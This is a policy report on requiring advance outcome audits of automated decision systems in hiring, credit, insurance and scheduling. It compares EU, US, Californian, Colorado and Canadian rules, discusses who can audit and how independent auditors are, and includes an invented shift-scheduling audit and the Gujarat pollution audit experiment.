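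Critics can reply that checking requirements without measuring outcomes only certifies a process. A provider can show that it listed the risks, wrote the documentation and declared its system's accuracy without anyone knowing whether applicants are better off. The requirements are also less predictable than their defenders suggest, because they call for "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk without setting thresholds. The EU delayed its rules on hiring and credit by sixteen months partly because companies had no standards defining such terms.

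The argument about uncertainty is convincing when a provider sells a product, but much weaker when a particular deployer first uses it. The lender in the example knew how many smaller loans its officers made and had already decided to stop offering them, so it could see who would lose without a sophisticated forecast. Where the effects are uncertain, the deployer can run a pilot, which a provider with no customers yet can't easily do. It therefore makes sense to keep the product check for the provider and require an outcome audit from the deployer, at least for large-scale decisions that are hard to reverse. A small company that hires five people a year could reasonably be exempt, since an audit might cost more than the software.

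EU law seems to leave member states some room to require outcome audits. According to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Article 27 sets a minimum for public-sector deployers, and national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny before deployment. The paper also argues that providers' duties are fully harmonised so that AI products can circulate freely. On that reading, a member state could require its welfare agencies to compare a new system with their caseworkers, but it could not make the comparison a condition for selling the software.

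The table lists the assessments that the Act provides for.

| Who assesses | What | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, under internal control | Its quality system, documentation and development process, for hiring, credit and most other listed uses | Before sale or first use, and after a substantial modification | The provider declares conformity and may sell the system |
| Notified body | The same requirements in more depth, for biometric systems without fully applied standards | Before sale or first use, after a substantial modification, and in periodic audits | Certificate or refusal |
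| Provider or notified body, depending on product law | A regulated product, including the AI requirements | Before sale or first use | The product may be sold if it complies |
| Provider, under Article 6(3) | Whether a system with a listed use poses no significant risk | Before sale or first use | No conformity assessment, but the provider must register the system |
| Deployer, under Article 27 | Risks to affected groups from its own use | Before first use, with later updates | It notifies the authority and needs no approval |
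| Market surveillance authority, under Article 82 | Whether a compliant system still presents a risk | After sale | The company responsible must remove the risk |

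## Which other laws and bills require outcomes to be assessed in advance?

Outside the European Union, no law in force appears to require private companies to commission a full outcome audit. Several rules require part of one, usually a forecast that a company or agency writes about its own system. The closest proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which Representative Yvette Clarke and 21 co-sponsors introduced in the US House in December 2025. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

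### What the AI Civil Rights Act would require

The bill covers software that makes or helps with decisions about jobs, pay, housing, credit, health care, insurance claims and much else. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, such software is covered even if it only "facilitates human decision making" (*HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, 2025). A tool like nH Predict would therefore count even if doctors made every coverage decision. A public agency, such as a welfare office that buys a fraud-detection tool, does not seem to be a deployer under the bill, which limits that term to commercial use. The company that built the tool would still have duties as its developer.

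The process has four steps:

1. **Preliminary evaluation.** Before offering or using the system, the developer considers whether any expected use could plausibly cause harm, and the deployer does the same for its own intended use. A company that finds no plausible harm sends its reasons to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and doesn't need an auditor.
2. **Full evaluation.** If harm is plausible, the company must hire an independent auditor before going ahead.
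3. **Certification.** The company certifies that the system is unlikely to cause harm, unjustified group disparities or deception, and that its benefits to the people affected probably outweigh the harms to them.
4. **Yearly follow-up.** The deployer checks each year whether the system has caused harm. If it has, an independent auditor assesses how much and why.

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the system, and must not work for or have a financial interest in a company that builds, sells or uses it. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest.

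The developer's auditor examines the system's design, training data and tests, including whether test conditions resembled real use. The deployer's auditor examines how the system will contribute to decisions, whether it is necessary and proportionate, what benefits the deployer expects, and which existing process it will replace. Both auditors must describe the potential for harm, suggest alternatives, and record any consultation with the people affected.

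The deployer's evaluation is very close to an outcome audit, since it concerns one company's actual use and includes a baseline. But the bill requires only a "description of the baseline process". An auditor could accurately describe an insurer's claims department without counting how many valid claims its staff deny. The bill also doesn't require a numerical forecast.

The certification is the closest these rules come to letting an audit result block deployment. A company whose auditor predicts serious discrimination would have to fix the problem before it could honestly certify the system. However, the company signs the certificate itself, and the FTC doesn't have to approve it before launch. The wording is also a problem, because a system that makes decisions on 100,000 people will probably harm at least one of them in a way the bill covers, however much it helps the rest. Read literally,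 the first part of the certificate would rule out that system, and comparing benefits with harms would have no purpose. A court would have to decide how much harm the certificate allows.

The company must send a full evaluation to the FTC within 30 days and publish a summary, from which it may remove trade secrets. After a full yearly assessment, the deployer sends a summary to the developer, who must compare the system's real performance with the results of tests done before launch. This would produce paired forecasts and results, which are scarce today. However, a deployer doesn't have to hire an auditor if its own yearly check finds no harm, and the check may find none because the deployer didn't measure harm.

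Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP counted at least six mandatory assessments in an earlier Senate version of the bill. In *A view from DC*, he calls the result "audits all the way down" and asks who would audit the auditors. Companies that find no plausible harm would have a much lighter burden, so how much a company must do depends heavily on how the bill defines harm.

### Which harms the bill leaves out

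The bill defines harm as a more than trivial adverse effect on a person or group that meets at least one of three conditions: the effect is based on a protected characteristic, it involves force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention, or it infringes a constitutional right. Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments, so the third condition would rarely apply to an insurer or a shop.

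Many ordinary economic losses meet none of these conditions. The table applies the definition to some invented cases.

| Case | Harm under the bill? |
|---|---|
| An insurer's tool wrongly denies more valid claims, equally in every group | No |
| The extra denials mostly affect people with limited English | Probably |
| Scheduling software cuts every worker's paid hours | No |
| Software sets a pace at which more warehouse workers get hurt | Probably not, unless the pressure amounts to coercion or intimidation |
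| An app raises its price when a customer's phone battery is low | No |
| An app raises its price for customers whose purchases suggest an illness | Probably |

In the earlier insurance example, the tool left 40 more people with a lasting wrongful denial. If those 40 people came evenly from every group, the insurer could truthfully report that no harm was plausible, and no auditor would have to examine the tool.

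The bill's long list of protected characteristics narrows the gap. It includes income level, disability, medical conditions, age and limited English proficiency, so the bill would probably cover the second version of the example if the people who rarely appeal are poor or read English badly. Patients could also argue that a tool treats them according to a medical condition when it predicts their need for nursing care from their illnesses, though an insurer would reply that every medical decision does that.

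Adding "economic loss" to the definition would make it too broad, because it would count every refused loan, including loans the applicant could never have repaid. It would be better to add wrongful denials, and losses of pay, hours or money greater than those under the existing procedure. The auditor would then have to measure the baseline, not just describe it.

### How California's AB 1018 lost its audits

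California's AB 1018 was originally about testing and audits, but its final version was about notices and appeals. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, had failed with similar bills in 2023 and 2024. The April 2025 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), covered public and private systems that make or facilitate important decisions, and it had two layers.

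Developers would have written a "performance evaluation" before releasing a system and at least once a year afterwards. For each intended use, they would have reported the expected accuracy, any intended difference in how the system treats protected groups, and any reasonably likely difference in results. An independent auditor would have checked that they had done this properly. The second layer would have applied to deployers whose system affected at least 6,000 people in three years. They would have hired an auditor to assess the system's actual effects by 2030 and every three years after that.

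The committee called the first layer, the assessment before launch, forward-looking and the second, the assessment in real use, backward-looking. Together they did not amount to an outcome audit, because the first mostly covered the software and the second came after the system had already affected people. Neither required comparing the system with the procedure it replaced.

The committee's analysis describes another accurate model that could have done serious harm. The model was trained on a hospital's pneumonia records and recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Asthmatic patients had died less often, but only because asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous that the hospital automatically gave them extra care.

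The bill passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025 and then passed two Senate committees, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that in July Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the deployers' audits, delay the developers' audits until 2030, and remove people's right to opt out of an automated decision. In September she postponed the bill to 2026 to allow more talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters (2025) reported.

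By August 2026, the remaining assessment and audit requirements had also been removed from AB 1018. The Orange County Business Council welcomes their removal in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) but still opposes the bill as another layer of regulation. The August 28 text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, required developers to give deployers instructions and technical information. Deployers had to tell people about the system and explain the software's role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision. Deployers with more than 25 employees also had to let people correct their data and appeal.

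These rights could have reduced lasting harm, as better correction did in the insurance example, but nobody would have had to find out in advance whether appeals would work, or for whom.

On August 30, one day before the two-year session ended, AB 1018 was waiting for a Senate floor vote. It appears to have died without one. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, does not include it among the passed bills it highlights.

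The governor did sign a narrower bill, SB 947, according to Alajaji (2026) in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that no other US state has such a ban. The law restricts how employers use a system but doesn't require anyone to forecast its effects on workers.

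### The arguments over AB 1018

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to assess themselves. It argued that because few auditors exist, requiring companies to hire them would let auditors charge inflated fees, which businesses would pass on to customers. The Assembly committee accepted that audits can be expensive and pointed to the threshold of 6,000 people. A $60,000 audit would cost $10 for each person affected at the threshold, but only 10 cents per decision for a company that makes 600,000 decisions. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt small deployers but not large insurers. The shortage of auditors was a stronger objection in 2025, although a delay like the one Bauer-Kahan offered developers would also have given deployers' auditors time to establish themselves.

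The coalition also worried about trade secrets, because auditors would see sensitive material. The bill allowed companies to redact secrets from the documents they handed over and exempted the reports from public-records requests. The state attorney general could still demand an unredacted copy. The protections for companies were fairly strong, perhaps too strong, because an auditor can't assess what a developer has redacted.

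The opponents had a better case on vagueness. They objected that terms such as "consequential decision" and "automated decision system" were too broad, and that the bill set fines of up to $25,000 per violation without making clear what counted as one. The committee conceded that the definitions arguably included tools that "pose little threat of discrimination", and that the meaning of a violation might need clarifying. The August 2026 text narrowed the bill to systems that evaluate a particular person or predict something about them, and excluded spreadsheets, among other things.

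The bill's supporters, led by the Service Employees International Union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, argued that testing before use makes businesses understand the tools they buy. The Senate committee added that mandatory audits stop competitors from saving money by skimping on safety. It also saw the audits as a source of evidence for courts and regulators, which have limited technical expertise.

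The coalition's most interesting objection was that human decisions may be just as flawed, so burdening software could push businesses back to a worse procedure. This may well be true of some businesses, but nobody can tell which ones without measuring how well the human decisions work and comparing the software with them. The objection therefore supports doing that assessment, although the coalition asked for less.

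Oddly, the July 2025 version of the bill required a company to stop using or supplying a system if it missed the deadline for a required audit, but not if the audit's results were terrible. The bill's supporters relied on other laws to deal with bad results, since an audit that revealed discrimination would be useful evidence in a lawsuit. It would be much less useful to people whom the system harmed in other ways.

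### Colorado's law and federal pre-emption

Colorado passed the first broad state law on the subject in May 2024. Like the federal bill, it was concerned with discrimination. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to write their own impact assessments, which the attorney general could have asked to see.

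It never took effect in that form. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law seems to drop the impact assessment and rely on notices, explanations and human review. AB 1018 took a similar course in the summer of 2026.

Federal pressure may have contributed. In December 2025 President Trump criticised Colorado's law in an executive order and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general ban on state AI rules, so California's existing rules still apply unless a court blocks them.

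### California's privacy rules

The strongest duty now in force on private companies in the state comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency. Since January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law have had to write a risk assessment before using personal data in certain ways, including to let software replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses that were already using data in these ways before then have until the end of 2027 to write the assessment.

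The business weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, and the harms it may consider include discrimination, higher prices and lower pay. The rules cover more kinds of harm than the AI Civil Rights Act does, but they cover fewer systems, since a business could argue that a tool that only advises its staff is exempt because it does not replace their judgement.

The business assesses itself and sends the agency summary information, providing the full report only on request. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use of data when the risks outweigh the benefits, but the rules set no measure for either. Benefits to the business also count, so an employer could weigh its own savings on recruiters against the losses to qualified applicants whom its software rejects, and conclude that the benefits are greater.

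### Rules that governments set for themselves

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum with rules for US government agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, and offer a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment. Birhane and colleagues accept this limited kind of separation in an internal audit.

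An agency that doesn't follow these practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. As in AB 1018, the trigger for stopping is a missing safeguard. An official can accept the risk and proceed even if a completed assessment predicts that many people will wrongly lose a benefit.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making relies on a score from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions. Some questions give points for risk, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, each 25 percentage points wide. Other questions give points for safeguards, and a system that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score cut by 15%.

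Suppose a benefits system scores 55% for risk. That puts it at level three, where a human must make the final decision. If officials list enough planned safeguards, the score falls to about 47%, which is level two, where the software may decide by itself. Listing safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision before anyone knows whether they work.

Canada's system still has strengths. The department must publish the completed assessment, and for systems at level two or above it must also get an expert review and publish at least a summary of it. The questionnaire includes economic interests, which the AI Civil Rights Act mostly leaves out. But officials choose their answers from a list, such as a "moderate" or "high" impact, and don't have to estimate how many people will be wrongly refused. A department can use a system however high it scores, although one at level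 four needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

### What can stop a system

The table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule and status | Systems | Harms assessed | Who assesses | What others can see | What blocks use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Civil Rights Act: **pending** | Software that makes or helps with important decisions, mainly in business | Discrimination, coercion, breach of constitutional rights | The company, then an outside auditor if harm is plausible | Report to the FTC, public summary | Being unable to certify that harm is unlikely |
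| AB 1018, early July 2025 text: **abandoned** | Software that makes or helps with important decisions | Inaccuracy, differences between groups | The developer, with an outside check; an auditor for large deployers | Public summary, full report to the attorney general on request | A missing audit |
| AB 1018, August 2026 text: **apparently dead** | Software that evaluates individuals for important decisions | None in advance | Nobody | Notices to the people affected | No assessment result |
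| Colorado's 2024 law: **apparently replaced before it took effect** | High-risk AI | Discrimination | The deployer | Assessment to the attorney general on request | No fixed result |
| California privacy rules: **in force** | Software that replaces human judgement in important decisions | Risks to privacy, including some economic harm | The business | Summary information to the agency, full report on request | No fixed result |
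| US federal memorandum: **in force** | Agencies' high-impact AI | Effects on rights and safety | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Public list of uses | Missing safeguards, unless waived |
| Canada's directive: **in force** | Federal administrative decisions | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment | Officials, with expert review from level two | The completed assessment | No score, but level four needs ministers' approval |

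Under all three rules in force, the organisation that wants to use the system assesses it. New York City's bias audit law requires an outside auditor, but only for hiring software and one kind of harm, while the EU leaves most high-risk systems to self-assessment. The rules that can stop a system mostly do so because a document or safeguard is missing. Forbidding a system because its forecast outcomes are too bad would require a threshold, and no single number would suit bail, mortgages and shift schedules.

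Instead of setting a numerical limit, a law could forbid a deployer to launch a system if the audit predicts more lasting wrongful denials than under the present procedure, overall or for any group. This would sometimes be too strict. A fraud check that stops large thefts might be worth a few more wrongly delayed payments, and a lender whose staff had been unusually generous would find it harder to automate than one whose staff had been careless. The law could allow exceptions if the deployer published the predicted increase and its reasons, and a regulator agreed before launch. That would be slower than self-certification, but the regulator would see the forecast while the old procedure was still running.

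## Who performs the audit?

To forecast what a system will do to people, an auditor needs facts that no single organisation has. The developer knows the model, the deployer knows the setting, and the people affected know the consequences. All three therefore have to share the work, regardless of who signs the report.

Researchers often classify auditors by their contracts. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini call a company's own team a first-party auditor, a contractor a second-party auditor, and someone with no contract a third-party auditor. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract as internal, even an outside consultancy. In this report, "third-party" covers every auditor from outside the company being audited, so a company that advertises a third-party audit may have hired the auditor itself.

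### What each candidate knows

A developer's internal audit team can read the code, rerun tests and question the engineers. It can also stop a product early. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that became public in 2018. But the team knows customers' workplaces only second-hand, and companies rarely publish what their own auditors find.

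The deployer has the records of past decisions and knows how much time staff have for each case. Amsterdam could check its caseworkers for bias because it employed them. If the deployer bought the software, its staff could perform an outcome audit under the definition used here, because they didn't build it. They would be well placed to measure the baseline, but they would be judging their employer's purchase. They also seldom hear what happens to rejected applicants or dismissed workers.

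A hired firm may have examined similar systems for other clients. Such firms range from specialists like ORCAA to the "big four" accounting firms, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists among providers of "audits-as-a-service". Apart from payment, their weakness is that they examine only what the contract covers. If an employer asks only about bias by sex and race, the firm has no reason to count lost hours.

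Regulators can demand documents, compare companies and impose penalties. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fine came after drivers had lost their income. Birhane and colleagues found that regulators' audits tend to check procedures rather than effects. A public institute could employ economists and statisticians for many audits, but might lack the power to enforce its findings. The US standards institute NIST, for example, can't enforce its own guidance on AI.

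Journalists, academics and advocacy groups choose their own targets and can publish what they find. Reporters receive tips from the public, academics can develop new methods, and advocacy groups know how to turn a finding into a lawsuit or a campaign. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped reverse England's algorithmic exam grades. But these outsiders usually have to wait until a system is in use. The Missouri coalition could estimate the effects of a home-care algorithm in advance only because the state had announced it.

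Workers and affected communities know things that nobody has recorded. Simet and Bacciarelli describe Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. In the platform's data, these drivers would appear willing. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

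Workers can't see the model, though, and those who come forward may have had worse experiences than most. Their interests may also conflict with other people's. Claims staff can describe how a tool changes their work, but they don't represent claimants, who might welcome faster decisions.

### One audit of a shift-scheduling tool

In an invented example, a US supermarket chain with 2,000 hourly workers is considering a tool that predicts customer numbers and assigns shifts. Store managers write the rotas now. The auditor assembles a small team:

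| Team member | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | How would the tool's rotas differ from the managers'? | A replay of last year's sales and shifts |
| Labour economist | What would the changes do to incomes and resignations? | Payroll records, wages at nearby employers |
| Employment lawyer | Which changes would break a law or cost workers a legal right? | Contracts, rules on hours and notice |
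| Safety specialist | Would workers get enough rest? | Gaps between shifts, injury records |
| Staff from several stores | How do the rotas really work? | Their own experience |

The replay suggests that 300 workers who now average 31 hours a week would average 29. The economist calculates that each would lose $32 a week at $16 an hour. The statistician had no reason to treat 30 hours as a threshold, but the lawyer points out that large US employers generally have to offer health insurance, or risk a penalty, only to people who average at least 30 hours. These 300 workers could therefore lose their insurance, which may be worth several times the lost pay.

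The safety specialist then asks how often someone closes a store at 11 p.m. and opens it at 6 a.m. This happens 20 times a week in the managers' rotas and 90 times in the tool's, because nobody told the developer to avoid it. The developer can fix this by adding a minimum rest period.

The staff raise a problem with the replay. The records list most of them as available at almost any time, but they explain that managers give fewer hours to people who restrict their availability, so workers claim to be free and then swap shifts in a group chat. The tool would prevent these swaps by locking the rota once the chain had published it. If the 2,000 workers each have five shifts a week and swap 10% of them, that is 1,000 swaps a week. If workers can't come in for half of those shifts, locking the rota would leave 500 shifts a week unstaffed.

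The consequences depend on how the tool treats a missed shift. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders because its system reduced their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. In the supermarket, the developer has to say whether the tool does something similar, the lawyer has to say whether that is legal, and the statistician has to rerun the replay with realistic assumptions about when staff can work.

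If the auditor had interviewed staff last, to collect comments on a finished draft, the team would have had to redo most of its calculations. Someone has to combine the results into one forecast, because five separate reports could all be correct without mentioning that locking the rota would turn swaps into absences, and absences into lost hours.

*Can AI be Auditable?* recommends clearly defined roles for internal and external auditors. For the supermarket chain, the developer's internal team could run the technical tests and an outside auditor could check a sample of them, leaving the auditor more time for the stores. The auditor should measure the baseline directly, because staff don't follow the availability system described in the chain's records.

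### What surveys of auditors found

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people and 189 organisations connected with algorithmic audits, interviewed leading figures in the field and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Of these auditors, 78% checked a system's accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, and 74% said they assessed real-world outcomes. Only about half examined whether people could report harm or appeal, although appeals affect how much harm lasts.

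The auditors also involved affected people less than they thought they should. Of 46 who answered the question, 19 said it was critical to involve those most at risk, but only two supplied documents showing such involvement. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the difference. One internal auditor at a social media company had seen many workshops with "lots of sticky notes" and perhaps a couple of changes to products, but no effect on a model.

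Even a good audit may change little. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the auditee didn't make, and 53% lacked the power they felt they needed to require changes before deployment. Only 7% used a standardised framework and tools, so two auditors could ask different questions about the same system.

The survey predates New York City's bias audits, and most responses came from the United States. Nobody appears to have repeated it on a similar scale. Newer work suggests some of the problems persist. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors don't always have to publish their reports, which makes it harder for others to learn from them. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of how evaluators report on AI models, said people judge evaluators mostly by reputation and by impressions of their earlier work.

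Birhane and colleagues asked which audits lead to consequences for the organisations audited. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with examples from journalism, advocacy, government, law firms, consultancies and companies' own reports. Journalism had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American non-profit newsrooms, led to new rules, a federal settlement with Facebook over housing advertisements, and the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Academic audits more often ended with publication, but a few, such as a study of errors in commercial face analysis, led companies to improve their products.

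This comparison is biased in favor of journalists because it sets two of the most prominent newsrooms against hundreds of ordinary papers, and it misses cases where a consultancy privately persuades a client to cancel a product. It also measures impact rather than accuracy. A news story can force a company to withdraw a tool that was better than the procedure it replaced, and the story would still count as a success by this measure.

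Birhane and colleagues concluded that the type of auditor matters less than what the auditor does. Audits had more effect when they named a specific target, made specific demands and reached people who could act on them. They found few academic audits that looked beyond the software to the people and institutions around it. Their analysis included only 15 abstracts of such studies, one of which describes workshops about child-welfare algorithms with front-line staff and affected families. An outcome auditor needs to look as broadly as those workshops did and make a specific demand, such as "Don't launch until staff can swap shifts".

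### Workers' legal right to take part

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Throughout a project, employers must give the council the documents it needs about the introduction and use of AI tools, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026). The council can also call in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since a 2021 reform the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, as Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* and the National Law Review explain. The employer pays, but the two sides must agree on the expert and the fee.

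The expert's advice matters because the works council can withhold consent. An employer needs the council's agreement on working hours and on technology that can monitor staff, and a shift-scheduling tool may involve both. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council also has a say when AI supports decisions about hiring, promotion and transfers, according to the CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026). It can therefore delay the launch of a harmful tool, which most outside auditors can't do. But the council represents employees, not applicants or customers, and it has to decide whether to ask the expert for a forecast or only for a legal opinion.

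The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) creates similar rights for people who work through platforms such as Uber. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions that its automated systems make or support affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. The platform must involve workers' representatives and give them the results. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. The directive also protects the people who carry out the evaluation from dismissal for doing their job.

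The platform performs this evaluation on decisions it has already made and doesn't have to compare them with a baseline, so the evaluation isn't an outcome audit. The directive's consultation rules come closer. Before using a system, a platform must tell workers' representatives which main parameters the system uses and how much weight each has. It must also consult them on decisions likely to introduce or substantially change such a system, and they may choose an expert to help them. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate. A union could use its right to an expert to commission a forecast of earnings and accidents before launch, but the platform could reject the conclusions.

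Representatives of genuinely self-employed couriers can obtain the evaluation's results, but the directive gives them no role in carrying it out and no right to an expert's help. The directive doesn't cover employees of ordinary supermarkets or warehouses, even if their employer uses the same scheduling software as a platform.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status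 with sweeping new directive*). Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*), although under its own terms the directive is not a valid ground for reducing workers' protection. An evaluation is due only every two years, so even the four countries that met the deadline may have few results before 2028.

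### Is there a profession to do the work?

Illinois's AI safety law now requires an audit of AI developers. People already perform such audits, but they have no common training, entry requirements or methods. A July 2026 opinion column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, exaggerates this gap when it objects that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

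ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. A management system is a company's set of policies and procedures for developing or using AI. An auditor can properly certify that a supermarket assigns responsibility for its scheduling tool and reviews the risks, even if the auditor doesn't know how many workers will lose their insurance because of the tool.

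Individuals can also earn certificates. In 2025 ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched one in AI auditing for people who already hold an audit qualification. It builds on experience with controls and records, which is useful for checking a deployer's data but doesn't replace training in causal inference or interviewing. In the 2022 survey, formal accreditation was among the least popular proposals. Costanza-Chock and colleagues noted that it could exclude journalists and community groups, who have produced some of the most effective audits.

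No reliable count of audit firms seems to exist. The 189 organisations in the 2022 survey included universities, newsrooms and advocacy groups, and only 16 respondents said they had audited as contractors. Traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and venture capital largely drive the growing market, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). If so, AI auditors may adopt accountants' habit of checking documents, which suits conformity assessment better than forecasting outcomes.

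Demand for outside assessment of AI systems is rising. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US bills, executive actions and industry proposals for such assessment. It argues that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but warns that they struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure and to predict how people will use a system in different settings.

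Much of the demand for assessments in 2026 concerns the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models, such as whether one could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. An assessor needs biologists or security experts to test for these capabilities, and can do much of the work in a laboratory. An auditor forecasting how a screening tool will affect tenants needs someone who knows how landlords use a score, how many refused applicants find another home, and how long that takes. Both need people who can design experiments and report uncertainty honestly, but experience in one field is weak evidence of competence in the other.

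A law that requires outcome audits should specify the skills the audit team must have for each type of decision. For shift scheduling, these would include labour economics and workplace safety. Small employers couldn't afford such a team for each purchase, but a public institute or trade association could study a scheduling tool once in several typical workplaces. Each employer would then need to check only what differs in its own workplace, such as whether staff can still swap shifts.

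## Can an auditor paid by the audited company be independent?

An auditor paid by the audited company can still be independent if the company does not control the rest of the arrangement. Usually, though, the company also chooses the auditor, agrees on what the auditor will examine and decides who may read the report. The best evidence that this control matters comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors reported far more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them.

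### How a client can influence a forecast

Independence has at least five parts, and a company can grant some of them while keeping the others.

| Question | How the company can tilt the forecast |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | It can pick one known for optimistic assumptions |
| Who pays? | An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to avoid bad news |
| Who sets the scope? | It can leave out appeals, or applicants who gave up |
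| Who owns the findings? | It can bury a bad forecast, or publish one good sentence from a mixed report |
| What other business do the two do? | An auditor who also sells it consulting can lose much more than the audit fee |

These pressures can distort a measurement, but they distort a forecast more easily, because two auditors can reach different forecasts from the same evidence without either making a mistake. By contrast, if two engineers run the same software on the same records and report different error rates, one of them has made a mistake that a third can find.

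In the earlier insurance example, one auditor might expect the tool to wrongly deny 200 valid claims and the insurer to correct 30% of those denials. That leaves 140 people with a lasting loss, 20 more than under the existing procedure. A second auditor who expects 190 wrongful denials and a 40% correction rate would predict 114 lasting losses, six fewer than now. Both sets of numbers are plausible, and nobody could show before launch that the second auditor had favoured the client.

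An auditor has similar freedom in choosing the baseline and in judging severity. If the insurer was short of staff last year and left 150 claimants with a lasting loss instead of the usual 120, the forecast of 140 looks like an improvement when compared with last year, though it is higher than usual. For severity, an auditor can value a wrongly denied week of nursing care at its price alone or add the cost of a second hospital stay.

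A company's own audit team has little independence, because the company hires its members, pays them, assigns their work, owns their reports and decides whether to promote them. Outsiders therefore have little reason to trust a favourable forecast from that team.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

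Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
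2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

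Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

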